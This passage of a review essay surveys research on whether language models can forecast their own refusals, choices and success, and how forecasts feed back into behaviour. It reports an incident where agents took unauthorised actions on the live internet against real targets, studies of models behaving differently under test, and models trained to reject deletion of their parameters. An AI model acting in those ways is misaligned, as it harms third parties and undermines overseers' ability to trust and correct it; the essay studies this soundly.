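Models with reasoning abilities did no better at judging difficulty than models without them (68.3 against 68.7 per cent), although they answered more of the questions correctly. In the association test, the models predicted that far too many words would be on their lists. The score of 63 per cent is even less impressive because most of the words weren't on the lists, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored above 50 per cent. In the refusal test, nearly all the models erred mostly by answering questions that they had predicted they would refuse.

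*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) reported very different refusal results, using the same basic procedure with 300 requests, each in three wordings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted its refusals with 95.7 per cent accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 with 93.0, GPT-5.2 with 88.9 and Llama 3.1 405B with 80.0. Many of the requests were plainly safe or plainly harmful. Accuracy was much lower, between 56 and 79 per cent, on requests that the models refused in some wordings and answered in others. Much of that drop was unavoidable, because a forecast that ignores differences in wording can be right for at most two of the three versions of such a request.

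The score also depends heavily on what counts as a refusal. GPT-5.2 often declined part of a request and helped with the rest. When Gondil counted only complete refusals, the model's accuracy fell from 88.9 to 56.8 per cent. The two studies used different questions and different judges, so their findings about what the models can do don't necessarily conflict.

Gondil suggests sending low-confidence cases to a person. This would work well for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave its highest confidence rating for 85 per cent of requests and was right on 98.3 per cent of those. It would work badly for GPT-5.2, because 80 per cent of its errors came with the highest rating. These results don't show whether the models have privileged access, because Gondil didn't compare them with outsiders, who could also predict some refusals, such as a refusal to help build a bomb.

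### Explanations as forecasts

An assistant also gives information about its future behaviour when it explains a recommendation. If it says that it chose supplier A because A delivers faster, a manager will expect it to switch to supplier B if B becomes faster. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such expectations are right.

They gave 18 models questions about, for example, whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease. A second model, the predictor, saw the answer and guessed what the first model would say about a similar patient. It guessed once without the first model's explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes:

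gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

If accuracy rises from 80 to 86 per cent, for instance, the explanation has removed 6 of every 20 errors, a gain of 30 per cent. Over 7,000 pairs of questions, the gains ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent, depending on the model.

Mayne and colleagues also measured how much random sampling limits the gain. They ran two models repeatedly and calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always named the model's most likely answer. The ideal gain was 77.8 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 91.0 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, while the actual gains were 35.6 and 34.9 per cent. Randomness explains only part of the predictors' errors.

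For the models with published figures, between about 6 and 15 per cent of explanations misled all five predictors into giving the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 considered a car that would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. It chose to continue, on the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so a reader who relied on the stated principle would have predicted the wrong choice.

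Mayne and colleagues tested for privileged access by replacing each model's explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. In all five families, predictors gained more from the models' own explanations than from the replacements, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The advantage is small, but it held even when the outside model was stronger.

### Forecasting success

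In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave models 1,140 programming tasks and asked them to estimate their probability of solving each one before they tried it. They turned off reasoning in the models that have it, so that a model couldn't solve a task before giving its estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. Newer or larger models were generally no better at this, except among Anthropic's Claude models.

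In a second experiment, overconfidence could lose a model money. Barkan and colleagues offered the model nine tasks in a row, and it could decline any of them. Each task it accepted earned $1 if it succeeded and lost $1 if it failed. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve half. A model that predicted its own success perfectly would therefore earn 50 cents per offer on average, while one that accepted every offer would break even. GPT-4.1 could see its earlier failures but kept accepting offers nearly as often, and it made almost no profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half the offers, and its profits rose. Its probability estimates improved much less than its decisions, so it had mainly become more cautious.

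The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates. An assistant that puts its chance of success at 0.8 should take an even bet, and if the bet is bad, it's because the estimate is too high. Better decision-making wouldn't have helped these models much without better self-prediction.

More information did not reliably improve models' predictions of their own success. When models worked through long software tasks and gave a new estimate after every step, all the Claude Sonnet models in the test became more overconfident as they went on. Only four of ten models were significantly better at distinguishing success from failure at the end than after the first step. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found a particularly large error in a Gemini model, which estimated after finishing its tasks that it had succeeded at 77 per cent of them, when the actual figure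 was 22 per cent. Several newer generations have since overtaken the models in these tests, and Barkan and colleagues warned that calibration could improve quickly.

It is harder for a model to predict whether it will succeed at a task than to predict what answer it will give. The network's computations determine the answer, but whether the answer is right also depends on facts outside the model. A model that is wrong about a programming library is likely to misjudge its chances of completing a task that uses it.

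### Reading a forecast from the activations

Researchers can also predict a model's output from its internal activations instead of asking the model. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer of a network produces as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from these numbers. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained probes on the activations at the last token of the input, before the model had written anything. For the supplier question, such a probe would use the activations just after the assistant had processed the two quotes to predict "A" or "B".

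The probe makes a forecast only when its confidence is above a threshold; otherwise, the model writes its answer. Ashok and May chose the threshold using a separate set of examples, on which at least 90 per cent of the forecasts above it were right. They applied the method to a version of Llama that explained its reasoning before each answer. Across 27 datasets, stopping early whenever the probe made a forecast reduced computation by 65 per cent on average and never lowered accuracy by more than 1.4 percentage points.

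The probes could also forecast whether the model would decline a request. They gave confident forecasts for 83 per cent of the prompts in a collection of harmless and malicious requests, but for only 15 per cent in one set of questions that might have no answer. In both cases, more than 90 per cent of the confident forecasts were right. The later conference version of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* reports that a warning system built on probes cut successful jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) by 91 per cent.

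Like the models' own forecasts, the probes did worse when the answers were longer and could not predict whether an answer would be wrong. A probe shows that the network contains information about the coming answer, but the model might be unable to use that information in a reply. This may not matter to a developer who only wants a reliable warning. A probe needs access to the activations and training examples of each behaviour, though often fewer than a thousand, while a user can ask any model about any behaviour.

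An outside forecaster can also work without access to the model's activations. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) trains a separate model to read one record of a reasoning model's work and forecast how consistent the reasoning model's answers would be if it ran again, and how they would change if the input changed. Producing the training data requires running the reasoning model many times, but each forecast then needs only one run.

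### The dispute over privileged access

Binder's comparison between models, the cross-model results in *Me, Myself, and π* and the swapped explanations all point towards privileged access. But in each case, the outside predictor is a rather different model from the one it predicts. Llama may be better than GPT-4o at predicting Llama simply because the two models have different habits and gaps in their knowledge.

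Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tried to remove this difference. They tested 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. For each pair of sentences, they measured which one a model gave the higher probability, and separately asked the model which was better English. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than they match those of a model that differs only in those random numbers.

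Song and colleagues found that a model's replies matched another model's probabilities better when the two models were more alike, but matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity would predict. They got the same result in a test on predicting the next word and in an analysis of only the larger models. In the test on choosing the grammatical sentence, the correlation between a model's replies and its own probabilities never rose above 0.25, even though both usually favoured the correct sentence.

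Song and colleagues think Binder's result may reflect the fine-tuning and the lack of any control for similarity between models. The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because Binder's models were also poor at predicting themselves before training, and Song and colleagues tested only models without such training, on questions about language. Song and colleagues accept that larger commercial models might behave differently. But the evidence for privileged access would be much stronger if a model could predict its own behaviour better than a nearly identical model could.

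Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set a higher standard for introspection. They require a report to use information that isn't available from the input and to come from a part of the computation that represents the model's own states. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold would often be right without monitoring itself in this sense.

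Singh and colleagues then re-examined two well-known types of experiment, neither of which involves self-prediction. In the first, models had learned to report labels that researchers had computed from the models' activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did just as well, so the models might have been picking up clues in the text. In the second, models had to notice when somebody altered their activations. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone and told the model that it was obsessed with some topic. The models often reported these as alterations too, which suggests that they were detecting something unusual rather than tampering specifically.

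A similar confusion affects models' reports about their temperature. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model wrote a sentence and then reported whether its sampling temperature was high or low. When told to write something "crazy", the model generally reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting. Another model could guess the temperature equally well by reading the same text.

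Singh and colleagues grant that Binder's result could show privileged access, but not the kind of self-monitoring they have in mind. The manager doesn't need that self-monitoring, because an accurate forecast is useful even if the assistant makes it by doing in advance what it would do anyway.

### Three explanations of a correct self-prediction

Binder and colleagues think models probably predict their own behaviour by doing the task in advance, which they call self-simulation. Suppose a model has to name the second letter of the word it would use to continue "Near the summits of Mount". Earlier layers of the network might compute "Fuji", and later layers pick out the "u". Self-simulation would also explain why predictions fail for stories, since the network can't compute a whole story before it replies.

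A model might instead have stored facts about itself in its parameters during training, such as "this model refuses requests about weapons", which it could recall in the same way as facts about any other system. According to the similarity account, the model predicts what a model like itself would do, and it is more like itself than any other model is. It has no special source of information about itself.

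| Explanation | After training that changes behaviour without describing the change | Compared with a near-twin |
|---|---|---|
| Self-simulation | Forecasts follow the new behaviour | The model predicts itself better where the two differ |
| Stored facts | Forecasts go out of date | No advantage if both have learned the same facts |
| Similarity | Forecasts may follow the new behaviour | No advantage beyond the degree of likeness |

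When GPT-4o learned to answer more like Claude, its forecasts changed along with its behaviour, which is evidence that stored facts aren't the whole explanation. But the forecasts changed only partly, and the models that Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned on records of their own behaviour still described some of their old habits, so stored facts probably contribute something.

Comparing near-twin models distinguishes self-simulation from similarity, and Song's results favour similarity for models without special training. Comparing Llama with GPT-4o cannot settle the question for Binder's trained models. A better test would train two near-twins to predict the same one of them, then use only prompts that the twins answer differently. On other prompts, the second twin could predict the first correctly just by simulating itself.

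*Me, Myself, and π* includes a small experiment that shows how a model could come to predict itself without being trained to. The researchers fine-tuned a model to respond to 500 questions with randomly chosen words. They then repeated the questions and asked what its first or second word was likely to be. It named the trained words more often than before. A question about a hypothetical answer contains the original prompt, so the prompt may simply trigger the learned response, which would be a very basic form of self-simulation.

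Changing an internal state is the most direct way to test whether a report depends on it. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models to report the activation of a single neuron. The reports were accurate on ordinary text, but when the researchers overwrote the neuron's value, many reports no longer tracked it, especially for neurons in later layers. The models had learned to infer the usual value from other signals. The researchers largely fixed this by also overwriting the values during training and rewarding reports of the new ones.

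The same method could test self-prediction. If researchers altered the activations that lead an assistant to recommend A, a forecast based on self-simulation should change along with the recommendation, while one based on a stored fact should not.

### When judgement and conduct diverge

An assistant that calls an action wrong is not thereby predicting that it won't take that action, though people often treat its moral judgements as predictions. In a 2026 incident, AI agents behaved in ways that people would most want to predict. The UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had given agents a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Investigators found 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, which was running without its filters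 against misuse for cyberattacks. The institute declared a security incident and contained it within about an hour of discovering it.

Suppose a model called such an attack harmful when someone described it, but later carried it out anyway. The model would not have mispredicted its behaviour, because nobody had asked it what it would do. A model could in principle condemn an act and correctly predict that it would commit it. But anyone who had treated the condemnation as a prediction would have been wrong, much like the reader who trusted GPT-5.2's principle about not intervening.

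Even a direct forecast may mislead if a model behaves differently when tested. Mayne and colleagues occasionally saw signs of evaluation awareness in their models. In the standard test of self-prediction, a model may detect that both the hypothetical question and the separate run are tests. Its forecast could then match its behaviour during testing but not in ordinary use. A company that wants to rely on its assistant's forecasts should compare them with the recommendations the assistant makes in actual use, with its usual instructions, tools and files.

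## When a language model reads its own forecast

In the standard test of self-prediction, the model never sees its forecast again. The assistant in the supplier example does. The forecast can stay in its context, or developers can train a later version of the model on text that includes it.

### Mistaking one's own words for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a mistake that a text predictor can make when it reads its own output. In the paper's example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knew where the prize was and always opened the right box. The expert opened each box half the time, so the model, which isn't told where the prize is, picks one at random. But in every record the opened box held the prize, so after picking box 1 the model assigns probability 1 to the prize being there,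 although the correct probability is still 1/2.

The supplier example shows the same mistake with less extreme numbers. Suppose the assistant learned to write from the files of human buyers. Each buyer had visited both factories and knew which supplier was better. They named that supplier 90 per cent of the time in a forecast, and again 90 per cent of the time in the recommendation. The assistant has visited no factories and thinks A and B equally likely to be better. It writes "I will probably recommend A", which at this point is a coin toss, and then reads the line as if a buyer had written it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is better becomes

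(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

The remedy is to treat the line as an intervention, which removes the link between the text and its usual causes. The factors 0.9 and 0.1 then drop out of the calculation, because the assistant was equally likely to write the line whichever supplier was better.

| What the file contains | Probability that A is better, line as evidence | Line as intervention |
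|---|---|---|
| The assistant's line, once | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| The same line, twice | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| The line once, and an outside report for B that is right 70 per cent of the time | 0.79 | 0.30 |

In the last row, the assistant still favours A although the only real evidence points to B. The mistake also makes it recommend A with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 after writing the line once, when the correct figure is 0.5. This is one possible source of the slope in an assistant's reaction function.

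Ortega and colleagues ran a longer version with five slot machines and an expert who knew which was best and played it 60 per cent of the time. In three runs of 20 plays each, a model that took its past plays as evidence tended to repeat them, and twice it settled on a wrong machine. A model that treated its past plays as interventions ended up playing mostly the best machine in all three of its runs.

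A model can learn the correction during training. The model chooses an action, the expert then shows what they would have done at that point, and the loss depends on the probability the model gave to the expert's action. But this requires an expert who can respond to situations the model has created. Language models learn mostly from recordings, and how to teach the correction from recordings alone is an open problem.

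The mistake is small if the rest of the context already gives a clear answer. When both quotes are in the file and clearly favour B, the assistant's earlier line adds almost nothing. Treating the line only as an intervention can also be a mistake. If the assistant wrote its forecast after reading an inspection report that has since dropped out of the context, the forecast carries information about the suppliers.

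The model needs to be right about who wrote the line and what the writer knew. For example, an assistant that knows it wrote a line by tossing a coin learns nothing about the suppliers from reading it. The embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues regularly use their own actions as evidence. They can do so without lasting error because their hypotheses include the process that produces those actions.

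### A story that contains its own forecast

Participants in online discussions of AI safety have imagined a predictor that drafts a story about the future and revises it until it is as plausible as possible. In the story, an important person consults a forecaster with an excellent record and acts on the answer. A draft in which this forecast fails looks implausible, so the predictor changes the forecast to match the events. But the events depended on the old forecast, so the predictor changes them too, and it keeps revising both until they agree. The predictor would then have found a fixed point without any model of itself, just by treating some forecaster as reliable.

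Looking for plausible text doesn't have to end this way. In the case of the contrary assistant, the predictor might believe that the forecaster is right 95 per cent of the time and that the assistant obeys its contrary instructions 99 per cent of the time. Multiplying the two gives a rough measure of plausibility.

| Story | Plausibility |
|---|---|
| Forecast A, recommendation B | 0.05 × 0.99 ≈ 0.050 |
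| Forecast A, recommendation A | 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 0.010 |

The story with the failed forecast is more plausible. If the predictor assigned only a 90 per cent probability to the assistant obeying its instructions, the figures would be 0.045 for the failed forecast and 0.095 for the successful one, so the story with the successful forecast would be more plausible. That story would be consistent, but only because the assistant in it ignores its instructions, which the real one doesn't do.

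An ordinary language model writes the forecast first and then the events, without going back to revise the forecast. If the forecasts in its training text were reliable, A will follow "probability of A: 0.8" in about 80 per cent of its stories, and "probability of A: 0.2" in about 20 per cent. Within the stories the reaction function is therefore f(p) = p, and every forecast is correct, but the real assistant's reaction function may be different, such as 0.3 + 0.5p. Generating plausible text makes the forecast agree with the events in the story. To reach a forecast that is correct in the world, the predictor must also know the real reaction function and be able to revise the forecast accordingly, and that function must have a fixed point.

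The assistant can also arrive at one simply by being asked repeatedly. Suppose the manager keeps asking for p, every answer stays in the file, and each time the assistant works out how it would react to its latest answer. The manager then carries out the revision procedure without meaning to, and the answers approach 0.6.

### How to measure a reaction function

A developer who wants to know f for a real assistant could measure it directly:

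1. Prepare a file with the two quotes and a line that gives the assistant's earlier forecast for A.
2. Make eleven versions with forecasts of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and a twelfth with no forecast.
3. Run each version 400 times in fresh conversations, with the assistant's usual settings, and count how often it recommends A.
4. Plot this share against the forecast. The curve is f, and it crosses the diagonal at the fixed points.

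With 400 runs, the standard error of each share is at most 0.025. If the eleven points lie on a straight line, they determine its slope to within about 0.05. Identifying a jump would require extra versions, for example at 0.48, 0.49 and 0.51, because the eleven points are too widely spaced to distinguish a jump from a steep slope.

The developer has to choose the forecasts. If the assistant wrote them, a good offer from A would raise both the forecast and the chance of a recommendation, and the plot would slope upwards even if the forecast had no influence. The developer can also repeat the test with the same numbers under another forecaster's name, to see whether the assistant reacts to the number or to the forecast being presented as its own.

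### What models do with their earlier answers

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues ran a similar experiment in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025). They asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then asked again, usually with advice that supposedly came from another model. In half the conditions the model could see its first answer, and in the other half "xx" replaced it. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, changed 13.1 per cent of the answers it could see and 32.5 per cent of those it couldn't. Without advice, it never changed a visible answer. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21, although the answer contained no new information.

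The model was not just copying the displayed answer. In an easier task, picking the even one of two numbers, the researchers sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model abandoned these replaced answers 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8.8 per cent for its real answers. In another variant of the latitude task, they told the model that the visible answer came from a different model. The effect disappeared, and the model changed its answer in 33.2 per cent of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3 per cent when it was hidden.

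Ortega's account alone can't explain that last result, because a predictor that treated every line as the work of an informed author would rely on another model's answer too. Kumaran and colleagues instead suggest a drive for self-consistency, like the one psychologists have found in people. If they are right, "your forecast was 0.8" may shift an assistant towards A more than the same number from the purchasing department would.

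Their data also suggest that a small difference in a model's confidence can sharply change its reaction. When advice contradicted Gemma's hidden first answer, Gemma switched almost every time if its initial confidence was below a threshold, and rarely if it was above. The threshold was 0.92 for an adviser with a stated accuracy of 60 per cent. These results concern advice, but if a model's reaction to a forecast changed as abruptly, a correct forecast would be hard to find or to state precisely enough.

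In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models a questionnaire about how they meant to behave in a specific task, then gave them the task. When both were in the same conversation, the average correlation between stated intention and behaviour was 0.40 across tests of risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy (giving in to other people's opinions). For sycophancy alone it was 0.47, but this correlation collapsed when the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations. The models' sycophancy therefore seems to have depended more on the answers already in the conversation than on any lasting tendency.

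Claude 3.7 Sonnet's forecasts, by contrast, correlated negatively with its behaviour in the same conversation (−0.73 for honesty and −0.40 for sycophancy), as we would expect if it acted against them. Correlations can't establish that it did, though, because the models wrote their own forecasts, and whatever shaped a forecast may also have shaped the behaviour.

Asking a model for a forecast may change its state, whatever the answer. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, used probes to track four mood-like states, such as interest and focus, in eight small and medium-sized models. Asking a model to rate one of these states moved the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and asking about the length of the last reply moved it just as far. They removed each question before the conversation went on, so their results don't show whether such a shift affects later behaviour.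 Still, a careful measurement of f should include a condition in which the experimenter asks for the forecast and then deletes the answer.

A choice that isn't in the context does little to constrain a model's later outputs. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026), models secretly picked a target for a game of twenty questions and answered yes-or-no questions about it. Most changed targets during every game, and the target changed on anywhere from 17 to more than 50 per cent of turns.

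Writing a commitment down doesn't guarantee that the model will keep it. *Empty Commitments* (2026) cites experiments in which models broke public promises for gain. The paper itself is about promises that an agent could never have kept, for instance because it would no longer be running when the time came. The probability that the agent will keep such a promise is zero, whatever it announces.

None of these experiments varied a numerical forecast of a model's own behaviour and measured how often the behaviour followed. The number that Kumaran and colleagues systematically varied was the adviser's accuracy. The slope of 0.5 in the supplier example is therefore an assumption, and the evidence doesn't show whether a typical slope is even positive.

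### Forecasts that become training data

A forecast can enter a later model's training data if someone publishes it and developers collect it. Ortega and colleagues warned that retraining a model on a large amount of its own output would only confirm its mistakes. Training a model on many predictions that AI systems will misbehave might also teach it to misbehave.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models differed only in what their training text contained about AI. The researchers added synthetic news stories, research papers, fiction and other documents to the training text of two models. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the text and described AI systems facing a high-stakes choice. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

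Each trained model then answered 4,174 questions that described a situation and offered two actions. One action was misaligned, meaning it went against what the AI's developers intended, for example by deceiving them or avoiding shutdown. The added documents covered the situations in about two thirds of the questions. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

| Training text | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
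|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a far larger effect than the bad ones, and only the good ones affected situations that the documents didn't cover. We can treat the share of documents with a badly behaved AI as a forecast of how often the resulting model will behave badly. That rate was 0.09 when the share was 0 and 0.51 when the share was 1. If the rate rises in a straight line between these two points, which they can't show on their own, a share of about 0.16 would be a correct forecast.

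The benefit of good examples persisted after further training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text. The harm from bad examples disappeared after the same further training, and the model trained with them did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Adding the good examples only in the last 1 per cent of the initial training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. The models lost 2 to 4 percentage points on general ability tests.

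Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, and the models were much smaller than leading commercial ones. Choosing between two written options is also very different from working as an agent for hours. The word "self-fulfilling" in their subtitle may not fully describe the result, because the documents explained why the AI rejected the other action. The models may have learned from those reasons at least as much as from the expectation that AIs behave well.

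*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes five models trained on statements about what the model is, with no mention of any preference or action. Versions that had learned to identify with their own parameters rejected a proposal to delete those parameters 45 percentage points more often than before. Of 75 such comparisons, 72 went in the predicted direction. The models often became more willing to accept changes to things they didn't identify with, so the training didn't make them more protective in general. A description of a model can therefore change its behaviour without predicting anything.

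The fine-tuning by Blandfort and Pawar is the closest case to a model training on its own forecasts. Each of their examples paired a question about how many times in 100 the model would answer "yes" to a certain kind of question with the rate they had measured. They tracked how much a model's agreement with a statement depended on whether agreeing meant answering "yes" or "no". Training changed this dependence by 0.27 in a Llama model but only by 0.05 in a Gemma model. After one round, the Gemma model was close to a fixed point, meaning that the rates it had trained on were still nearly correct.

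Some of the apparent gain in self-knowledge came from the models becoming easier to predict. On a test of demographic bias, training raised the correlation between Llama's self-predictions and its behaviour by 0.22. But the correlation between its behaviour and a forecast based only on other models' behaviour also rose, by 0.13, because Llama had become more like them. Blandfort and Pawar always supplied true rates. Supplying wrong ones would show whether stating a forecast shifts behaviour towards the forecast, or whether this kind of training merely disturbs behaviour.

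### Forecasts made under test

A model may behave differently when it suspects a test, so its forecast of its own behaviour can be right in the test and wrong in ordinary use. Suppose the assistant follows the company's purchasing rules in 95 per cent of the runs it takes for tests and in 70 per cent of ordinary ones, and a researcher asks how often it will follow them. If it answers 95 per cent, the forecast matches the test results, but a manager who relies on it overestimates compliance in ordinary runs by 25 points. If it answers 70 per cent, the manager gets the correct figure, but the forecast looks badly wrong when compared with the test results. More test runs wouldn't reveal the difference between test and ordinary behaviour.

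There is little evidence on how much this affects self-forecasts. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, several leading models behaved almost perfectly in simulated workplace tasks, some of which offered conspicuous forbidden tools. The models may be that safe, or they may have recognised that they were being tested, and Blandfort and Pawar say their controls can't distinguish between these explanations. The study measured behaviour only in tests, so the size of any error in ordinary use is unknown.

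An overly favourable forecast doesn't prove that the model suspected a test. Blandfort and Pawar's models estimated rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for capable AI agents in general. A model that had simply learned to describe itself favourably would also predict less harmful behaviour from itself, even if it hadn't noticed a test.

Measuring a reaction function has the same weakness, since a file with an odd forecast may look like an experiment. A company could reduce this risk by changing only the forecast in a small random share of its real purchasing files. Someone would have to check the assistant's recommendations on those files before the company acted on them, and the assistant must not be able to tell which ones they will check.
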